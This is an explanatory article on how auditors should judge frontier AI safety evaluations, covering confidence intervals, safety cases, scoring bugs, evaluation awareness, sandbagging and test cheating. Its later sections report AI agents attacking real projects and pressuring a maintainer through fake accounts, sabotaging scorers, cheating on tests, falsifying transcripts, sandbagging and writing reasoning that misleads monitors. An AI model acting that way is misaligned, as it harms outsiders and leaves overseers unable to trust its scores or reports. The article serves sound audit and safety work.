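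A second team then puts more effort into elicitation, giving the model better tools, clearer instructions and time to check its work. The model now solves 9 of the 50 tasks, or 18%. The score is still below 20%, but the interval runs from about 9% to 31%, and a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would solve 9 or fewer about 44% of the time. The auditor can no longer accept the claim, because the developer has not shown that the true rate is below 20%, but can't conclude that it is above 20% either. If the score stayed at 18%, the testers would need roughly 1,500 independent tasks to bring the top of the interval under 20%.

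The first result accurately measured the model with weaker tools. The second matters more because the promise is about what the model can do, and a determined criminal would also look for better tools. OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability. Its framework calls for testers to use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should also consider training the model further, because attackers could do so. An auditor should check whether the testers took these steps and whether they stopped looking for improvements once the score approached the threshold.

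The auditor also needs a decision rule that the developer chose before seeing the results. Factories need a similar rule when they approve a production process from a small sample. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that if a factory only compares the estimated capability with the threshold, a process exactly at the threshold has about a 50% chance of approval. Requiring the confidence limit to clear the threshold reduces false approvals, but some acceptable processes then fail when the sample is small.

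The method of calculating the interval matters less here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Jeffreys and Wilson intervals, two alternatives to the exact method, performed best on simulated pass/fail data. The Wilson intervals for this example are about 3% to 19% and 10% to 31%, and lead to the same conclusions.

Suppose instead that the model fails all 60 independent tries. Its true success rate could still be close to 5%, because a model with a 5% rate would fail all 60 with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries approximates this limit.

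Even a success rate of a few percent can matter, because many attackers can try again. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The 60-try test would show no successes against the same model about 30% of the time.

All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the original 50 tasks were 10 tasks in five versions each, and results within each group had a correlation of 0.5. The 50 tasks would then carry about as much information as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or roughly 17, independent ones, by the same formula used for correlated AI checkers. Even if a model solved only 1 of 17 independent tasks, the interval would reach 29%. The developer's first result would then not have supported its claim, even with no change in elicitation. An auditor therefore needs to see the tasks as well as know how many there are.

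### Why passing a test cannot prove that an ability is absent

How much should a clean result, one with no failures, change anyone's mind? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two possibilities: that a model produces harmful output at an elevated rate *p*ᵤ, or at a lower, acceptable rate *p*ₛ. The evidence from *n* clean tries is the probability of that result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

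[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

A ratio near 1 means the result hardly distinguishes the two possibilities. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, if the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, so a clean result shifts the odds towards the safer possibility by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and a clean result is weak evidence.

Rarer harms require more prompts. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when the harm occurs at a rate of 1%, but about 460,000 at a rate of 1 in 100,000. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent tries, a clean result cannot double the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures.

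This is a good argument against dismissing all safety benchmarks, since a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures. But the calculation favors the tester by assuming that the tries are independent and that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in use.

A claim that the model *cannot* do something is even harder to support. A capable model might fail every time because the testers never found the right tools or instructions, and repeating the same poor method would add almost no evidence. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. By contrast, a single success that other testers can reproduce is enough to show that the model has the ability.

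Better methods help more than longer tests. Kaur describes an attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were acceptable. One failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, as much as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failure would not change the odds.

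These percentages are illustrative, not measured from real attacks. To estimate the real rates, testers would have to try the method on models whose abilities they already knew. An auditor should ask whether they did, because an attack's success rate alone cannot show how much evidence a failed attack provides.

### Does the safeguard work?

Red-teaming and refusal tests can show how well a safeguard withstands particular attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals on cybersecurity (confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test without the filters it uses in its products, so the result measures only one layer of protection. Four outside companies also attacked the model with its safeguards in place, and could see which of their attempts each safeguard blocked. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's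 criteria for severity.

The second result is more relevant to the product, but it depends on the four companies' skill, time and instructions. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. An auditor would want to test the repaired system with new attacks as well as the ones that prompted the repairs.

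A safeguard also works only where it is switched on. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, but does not apply this monitoring in one of its interfaces for software developers. In another, the monitor can flag some requests but can't automatically pause the conversation. Even a perfect test score for the monitor would not reveal either gap.

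The auditor needs a record of which safeguards run in each product, logs of what they flagged and how quickly staff responded, and reports of misuse that the safeguards missed. A lack of recorded incidents is reassuring only if the company would have noticed any that occurred.

### Are the published results accurate?

For this claim, the auditor can repeat the tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, says assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. One candidate would be Astra's score of 78.05% on a test of debugging OpenAI's research experiments, the equivalent of fixing 32 of 41 bugs. OpenAI placed it below the indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. The exact interval for 32 out of 41 is 62% to 89%, so a score only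 narrowly below the threshold would not support a firm conclusion.

An auditor who repeats a test can also repeat its mistakes. On September 22, nineteen days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks because it had configured the evaluations wrongly. An auditor using the same settings could have reproduced the wrong scores. The Frontier Model Forum separates replication from methodology review, in which assessors examine the scoring, the statistics and whether the test measures what it is supposed to. For example, a cybersecurity exercise might measure skill at puzzles instead.

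The auditor needs transcripts, scoring code, model version numbers and a list of every run the company carried out. Without that list, the auditor could not tell whether the company had run a test five times and published only the most favourable result, because the published number would still be correct.

### Did the developer follow its own framework?

Here test scores show what the decision-makers could have known, but not what they did with it. The main evidence for that is in dated records of the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, the advisory group's minutes, and the leadership's decision. Interviews can show whether the group debated the evidence or approved a decision the company had already made. OpenAI's current arrangements allow for some of this. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists discussions with employees among the protocols for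 its outside assessors.

Astra shows why the dates matter. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development if a model reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 7 it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability and was pausing any Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model, and on September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

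To decide whether OpenAI kept its commitment, an auditor would have to establish when the company specified the Critical standard and what work on Astra continued before then. The auditor would also have to decide whether a "cannot rule out" finding triggers the halt or only a confirmed one does. OpenAI may have good answers, but an auditor can't get them from a cybersecurity score.

The criteria may also change during the period under audit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was coming. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act and may define catastrophic risk differently. An audit report has to name the document and version the auditor used.

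### How a safety case tries to close the gap

At AAL-2, an auditor would check a safety case, a method that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing. The writer of a safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and lists "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail.

The method helps because nobody has to prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability. In the invented example, the developer could argue that the model rarely solves the dangerous tasks, that filters would block most attempts to make it do so, and that staff would detect and stop a persistent attacker. If stronger elicitation undermined the first step, the other two might still hold. The auditor can examine each step and check whether its failure would make the others fail too.

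A safety case can also make a weak argument look rigorous. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because that would take both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities.

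The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They first attacked the premise that severe harm requires stealth, which DeepMind had supported by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm. The reviewers cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, though nobody had hidden anything. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code. That loss is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better counterexample. The crash shows that one bad change can get through ordinary checks, but an accident is only indirect evidence of what a scheming model could do.

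The reviewers then judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show the abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use. The tests were narrow, and DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model. The reviewers concluded that tests of outward behaviour could not on their own justify a high-stakes deployment. They also wanted evidence about the company's processes and organisation, as regulators of aviation and nuclear power do.

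Barrett and colleagues judged the document by the standard for a real deployment decision, though they acknowledged that it may have been only a research exercise. Their criticism of the evidence is valid in either case, and they could make it only because DeepMind had published its argument and tests.

One response is to rely less on a model's inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts DeepMind's safety case to depend heavily on controls and other safeguards. It considers that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, and rates this as a serious threat to the argument from inability but irrelevant to the argument from controls. This approach is an improvement if the controls work, so the auditor has to examine the safeguards more closely, including whether they would hold against a model more capable than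 its scores indicate.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even a complete safety case leaves some risk, and critics can object that no auditor has the authority to call that risk acceptable. People disagree about how to weigh a small chance of mass death against medical advances or economic growth, and many people exposed to the risk have no say in the developer's decisions. On this view, voters and legislators should decide what risk is acceptable, and an auditor who decides it is presenting a political opinion as a technical finding.

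How to define severe harm is a political question. DeepMind has written that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society. An incident that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would be severe under the reviewers' definition but not under OpenAI's, and no experiment could show which definition is right. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other company's. Whether one company's carelessness should affect what the public has to tolerate from another is also a political question.

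An auditor doesn't have to set the limit. A financial auditor applies accounting standards that others wrote, and an AI auditor could likewise check a developer's evidence against a limit set by a legislature or regulator. Brundage and colleagues stress that auditing requires meaningful standards to audit against. Barrett and colleagues argue that where society has not agreed on a limit, the developer must at least state what scale of harm its safety case covers.

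This reply is convincing only when the limit is precise. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an auditor who decides what is sufficient is still making the political choice. A more defensible report would state which risks the company identified, how well it tested its safeguards, how much risk it estimated would remain, and who accepted that risk. It would also state that the criterion doesn't determine whether accepting that risk was right.

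Even with a numerical limit, someone must decide who bears the burden of proof. In the invented example, the model scored 18% against a limit of 20%, with an interval from 9% to 31%. If the developer has to prove that the true rate is below the limit, it must add the special safeguards. If a regulator has to prove that the rate is above the limit, the developer can release the model without them. The auditor can apply either rule, but a legislature or regulator should choose between them before anyone runs the test.

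## How can an evaluation result mislead an auditor?

In the invented example, the interval from 9% to 31% accounted only for chance in the choice of tasks. The result could also be wrong because the tasks had little to do with the dangerous ability, the scoring program marked correct answers wrong, or the model detected the test and performed below its ability. Adding more tasks would narrow the interval but would not reduce these other errors.

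### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. It is weak when designers replace a property that is hard to test with an easier one. Suppose a developer cites its model's score on a doctors' licensing exam as evidence that the model gives safe medical advice. Each exam question lists the relevant symptoms, but a real patient may leave out the one that matters. Safe advice then depends on the model asking about it, which the exam doesn't test.

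An auditor can ask for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. The test's scores should agree with those from other tests of the same property and predict something outside the test, such as doctors' ratings of real conversations. Testers can also check that the score changes when they edit a fact that the right answer depends on, but not when they only reword the question.

Exams written for people have a further weakness, because examiners assume that anyone who can solve the hard problems can also solve the easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The kinds of question that people found hardest tended to be the easiest for the models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which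 the models almost always got right, and much better at counting objects, where the models often made mistakes. The researchers had picked questions that trip up models, so the correlation may be different for other questions. Still, a high score on a human exam is poor evidence of any ability that the exam leaves out.

Contamination happens when test questions get into a model's training data. Developers collect much of this data from the web, where people post benchmark questions along with the answers. If a model can solve 60% of the questions without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them, it will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%. The inflated score matters more on a test of truthfulness or refusals, where it makes the model look safer than it is, than on a test of dangerous abilities, where it overstates the danger.

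One sign of contamination is a lower score on new questions than on old ones of the same difficulty. Another is an answer containing details that the model could not have got from the question, as when GPT-6 Astra exploited a published flaw other than the one it had been assigned. An auditor can search the training data, if the developer allows it, or insist on unpublished questions. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept 432 private. But to test a commercial model, testers usually must send the questions to its developer's computers. Kelly and colleagues also work for Google, whose models are among those tested. An auditor should therefore ask who has seen the private questions and whether developers keep copies of test traffic.

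Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Once the best models score close to 100%, a test can't show whether a new model is more capable than the last one, and faulty questions may account for much of the remaining error. Faulty questions are common even in new tests. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 groups of related questions that people could answer, after checks found problems such as ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys. Without these checks, the benchmark would have marked some models' correct answers as wrong. An auditor can find such faults with little effort by reading the questions that the strongest models still fail.

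### Averages that hide unreliability

A model can do well on average and still be unreliable. Kelly and colleagues tested models on 136 groups of four closely related questions and had each model answer every question six times. On single tries, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. They then calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

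If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of 6, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The score for a group is the product of this figure for its four questions. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. Its single-try score is 23/24, or 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four tries avoid the wrong answer, so its group score is 33%. This is why small differences in accuracy can become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

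A model can score low on consistency because it gets some questions wrong every time or because it gets some right only sometimes. Across the 18 models, which answered each question six times, the two causes each accounted for about half of the shortfall on average. A company could reduce the second problem by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, but this wouldn't help with the first. Astra's chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was 97.9%, and its chance of four correct answers was 97.5%, so when it missed a question, it usually missed it on all four tries. An auditor needs the result of every try as well as the average to tell the two causes apart.

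The auditor also needs to know how much reasoning the testers allowed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% for consistency at its highest effort setting but 35.3% at a low one. A business that uses the low setting can't rely on the higher score.

These figures don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in ordinary use, because a question was included only if at least one model in a panel of older models failed it. By the end, the panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which may have helped OpenAI's newer models in the ranking. People correctly answered 91% of the final questions they saw, but each person tried a question only once, so the study doesn't measure how consistent people are.

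Even the wording of a prompt can affect which questions look hard. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 models 2,365 school science questions in 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The reliability of a question's apparent difficulty in a single set-up was at most 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that the set-up makes no difference. In other words, at least a third of the variation came from something other than the questions. If a single set-up has reliability *g*, the average of *k* interchangeable set-ups has a reliability of

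*kg* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*g*)

If *g* is 0.65, using four set-ups would raise it to about 0.88. An auditor who wants to know which topics a model is weak in should therefore ask for results from several set-ups. One set-up may be enough for a rough overall score.

### Errors in the scoring software

Before a program can score an answer, it usually has to find the answer in what the model wrote. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, show how much this step can matter. They used their evaluation software, AuditKIT, to ask three models whether each of 100 sentences was positive or negative. At first the program accepted little more than the bare label. The researchers then added a rule that picked the label out of a longer reply, without changing the replies themselves:

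| Model | Score without the rule | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 58% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 90% | 96% |

The rule moved Qwen from second place to first. With only 100 sentences, the differences in the last column are not statistically significant, so neither ranking is firm. But the jump from 58% to 91% is too large to dismiss, and an auditor who saw only the first score would have misjudged the model. The lower score can be the right one if a product needs a one-word reply to work, because a correct answer in a long sentence is then a failure.

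Many testers have another AI judge the answers instead of using such rules, but this can produce very different scores. In another of Arora and colleagues' studies, two models answered 100 questions about Nvidia's finances. A rule that compared numbers marked 38% and 41% of the answers correct, while an AI judge accepted 83% and 87%. The rule used only the first number in each answer and treated "$26.97 billion" and "26,974 million" as different, although they are nearly equal. The judge belonged to the same model family as one of the two models. An auditor should have people score a random sample of the answers, including some that the judge accepted. Kelly and colleagues had a second AI recheck the answers that their judge had marked wrong, and it rated about 3% of them defensible, but this check could not find wrong answers that the judge had marked right.

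When a judge evaluates an agent, it may accept a convincing final message even though the task failed. AuditKIT can instead check the result directly, for example by checking whether a file changed. It also marks missing evidence as "unscored", because otherwise the software might report that an agent took no actions when the logging system had failed to record them.

### When the check on a test is broken

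The edited questions that auditors use to check construct validity have to pass through software as well. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked five safety benchmarks in this way using two small open models, and kept a record of what went wrong. They calculated how much the score moved after edits that changed a question's subject, then divided this by how much it moved after edits to its format or wording. A high ratio suggests that the benchmark responds to the property it is supposed to measure. The researchers found five kinds of failure in their own work:

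- Some edits never reached the model. A change to the labels on the answer options had no effect on any question in two benchmarks, because the scoring program built its own prompts.
- The program could not read many answers. It understood only 44% of one model's replies on TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong.
- The scoring did not follow the benchmark's design. A score of 99% looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype. In another case, a model scored 100% on a version of TruthfulQA that always listed the correct options first.
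- The error bars were wrong. The program should have compared each question with its own edited version, but an early version of the analysis drew the two sets of results separately.
- The ratio did not suit the benchmark. On BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the people in a question change. One model's answers did not change at all, but it also scored only 34% on questions with three options, so it may have been guessing.

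The researchers introduced one of the scoring errors while fixing another fault, and it was visible only in the raw output. The new program looked for the model's answer among the 50 most likely next words but usually found neither of the two words it needed, in which case it always chose the same default. Edits to format and wording therefore had no effect, while edits to the subject changed the answer key and moved the score by 0.2. Because the researchers had set a minimum of 0.01 for the ratio's denominator, a broken program would get a ratio of 0.2/0.01, or 20. That is higher than the ratios of 13.0 and 8.3 from the two soundest tests in the study.

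Li and colleagues turned these lessons into six checks that a result should pass before anyone relies on it:

1. At least 80% of the edits change the prompt that the scoring program uses, and a program that searches for answers can read at least 95% of them.
2. The score on the original questions beats guessing by at least two standard errors.
3. Edits to format or wording move the score by at least 0.02, so that the ratio doesn't rest on a number close to zero.
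4. The error bars compare each question with its own edited version.
5. The report states whether a change of subject is supposed to change the answer.
6. After every repair to the scoring code, someone inspects the raw output and adds a test that would have caught the fault.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks, and none could have, because the researchers had proposed the last two but not fully put them into practice. Three combinations were unsuitable for the method, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, two failed the numerical checks, and two were promising but unconfirmed. The study covered only two models and 200 questions per benchmark, so it shows that such errors happen, but not how common they are. It also doesn't show that any of the five benchmarks is invalid.

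An auditor can find many of these faults by running dummy models through the test, without reading the code. A model that always gives the right answer should score 100%, and one that guesses at random should score at chance. A model that always picks the first option should also do no better than chance, and checking this would have exposed the fault in the TruthfulQA test.

### What a test report should disclose

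Most of these errors don't show in the final score, so several researchers have proposed templates for reporting how testers obtained it. STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, covers the evaluations in developers' model reports, starting with chemical and biological risks. A report that follows it should explain how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to elicit the model's capabilities, how people did on the same tasks, and how the developer interpreted the results. An auditor could use STREAM to spot gaps in a system card, such as a score with no human baseline.

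In April 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards, which record who the evaluators were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The researchers found that most of the existing evaluation reports they read left out important facts of this kind, such as conflicts of interest and the level of access to the model.

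Li and colleagues want testers to publish their mistakes too. Their template has eight fields for each fault, including how the testers found it, which results it affected, what a reader would have believed, how much the score changed after the repair, and whether any of the problem remains. This is the most demanding of the three templates because a company has to admit that it almost published a wrong number. It would also have been useful for OpenAI's correction of Astra's health scores, where readers needed to know which settings were wrong and how much each score changed.

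Templates make omissions easier to see, but a complete form can still contain a false score. Automatic records help with some details. For example, AuditKIT computes a code from the model, data and settings, so different codes show that two runs used different configurations. Arora and colleagues warn that two runs with the same code can still produce different results.

### Models that recognise a test

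The errors described so far can occur even when a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can mislead an auditor by changing the model's behavior. The model may behave better because it suspects someone is checking its conduct, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

The second possibility became important after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise run by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and attacked a real open-source software project. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The test gave the model internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute notes that the public does not get these models in that configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment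 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the exercise with a program that imitated the internet. Before each replay, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked every time, even after 16 edits.

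The researchers also added to the summary an explicit instruction not to attack, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (95% interval roughly 3% to 31%). The instruction therefore made a large difference but was not a dependable safeguard. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked when they said that attacking would cause harm, although how often their answers and actions conflicted depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a model's answers about what it would do.

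Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read its reasoning to see why it held back in the other runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
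| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of 0% mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for holding back, but it and the other recent Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the challenge was a test of their conduct. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

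GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers left the model out of the earlier replays for this reason, and they are trying to make their simulations more realistic.

Reading a model's reasoning is the simplest way to measure its awareness of being tested, but it can miss many cases. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, but it identified such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the challenge was for. The question may have suggested the idea, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

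Even a rough measure of whether a model suspects it is being tested can change an auditor's conclusion. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misconduct is about 1%. But if the model wrote in 270 of those runs that it suspected a test, only the other 30 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the upper limit for those is about 10%. A report that gave only the 1% limit would be misleading.

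Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. An attack harms nobody if the model is right that its target is fake, but the model can be wrong, as it was in the July incident, when it called real targets fake. The researchers also found that all the clearly faulty arguments that models gave about the maintainer supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One such argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use these assistants. An auditor can report the behaviour together with the model's stated belief, without treating the rate of bad behaviour in the test as a forecast of real attacks.

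### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. A model might do it to avoid restrictions that would follow from a high score, or because its developer has trained or instructed it to. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that instructions could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. An auditor might suspect sandbagging if a model does worse than an older or smaller one from the same developer, or if it fails dangerous tasks but succeeds at harmless ones that need the same skills. Neither result proves sandbagging, since poor elicitation can have the same effect.

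*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes the AI Security Institute's tests of ways to detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Tests of behaviour failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, and methods that examine a model's internal workings also had problems.

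Further training was more successful. A single correct example of the task was enough to bring out the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model had been holding back. This hardly matters for a claim about a capability threshold, because the auditor can use the higher score whatever caused it. The method is harder to apply when nobody has a correct example of the dangerous task. It has worked on models that researchers taught to sandbag, but a model that learned to do so by itself might respond differently.

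### Tampering with the test

A model can also raise its score by cheating. The AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least once. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. No one had prompted the models to cheat, and the more capable models did not clearly cheat more often.

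Cheating can make a score too high, but the right correction isn't obvious. In a hypothetical case, a model passes 240 of 475 runs, or 51%. Testers find that it cheated in 67 runs and passed 40 of those. If they count the 40 as failures, the score is 200/475, or 42%. If they discard all 67 runs, it is 200/408, or 49%. With a threshold of 45%, the score is above the threshold only if the runs are discarded. Discarding runs is the riskier method if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, because the remaining tasks will then be easier than the original set. The testers should choose the method in advance, and the auditor should see both figures.

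Asking a model about cheating is an unreliable way to find it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the AI Security Institute asked models about their cheating afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. The institute adds that the models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning either. Bad arguments in that reasoning can also mislead monitors that read it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

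The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are an extreme example of tampering. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that the benchmark's designers had unintentionally made impossible. They soon found a way to produce a passing answer without solving the task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it.

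As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. An agent could have submitted its improper answer and passed, and an auditor who saw only the score would have credited the agent with solving an impossible task. Before relying on a benchmark like this, an auditor should ask whether an expert has solved each task, or at least whether anyone has shown that it can be solved.

The runs were not independent either, so the usual confidence intervals would be too narrow. The agents shared methods, divided up the work and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, so a single run no longer measures what one agent can do alone. An auditor can check for this by looking for contact between runs and for the same unusual methods in several transcripts.

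The transcripts may also be inaccurate. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although the changes it saw were small. Its investigation was limited because some of the agents' messages were missing from the data, and three researchers had six days at OpenAI to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

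Isolation and monitoring are the obvious remedies, but both have been only partly successful. OpenAI had meant its agents to work offline and apart from one another. In the AI Security Institute's incident, monitoring raised an alarm and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, but the agent had already submitted its malicious code to the public project. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the conditions in which many agents work. To establish what an agent did, an auditor should prefer logs recorded by a separate system that the agent cannot change, and compare them with the transcript.

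## What must an auditor see, and when must tests be repeated?

Many of the checks described so far depend on material that only the developer has, such as transcripts, training data and separate logs. An auditor's access limits which claims an audit can settle, however good the tests are. Developers mostly grant access through private contracts, so readers of an audit report often cannot tell how much the auditor saw. Even with full access, an auditor learns only how the system worked during the audit, and the developer may change the model the following week.

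### Five grades of access

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the product behaves today with its safeguards on | What the model could do without them, and which version answered |
| Test interface without safeguards | Abilities that prompting and tools bring out, and how much the safeguards block | That the test version matches the one on sale |
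| Model internals | Abilities that appear after further training or direct attacks on the network | How the developer trained and tested the model |
| Training and test records | Contamination, omitted runs and errors in published scores | That the records are complete and that managers acted on them |
| Staff and governance documents | Who knew what, who approved the release, and whether they followed the rules | That nobody is hiding a system or a decision |

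An auditor who can use only the public product can't tell whether a model is unable to answer a dangerous question or a filter blocked the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests may also prevent a statistically sound test.

A test interface removes some of these obstacles. The developer can switch off the filters, show the model's written reasoning and supply a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse. If this version completes 40 of 50 dangerous tasks and the product completes 2, the model can do most of the tasks, and the safeguards probably account for the difference. This is still black-box access, because the auditor can only send prompts and read the output.

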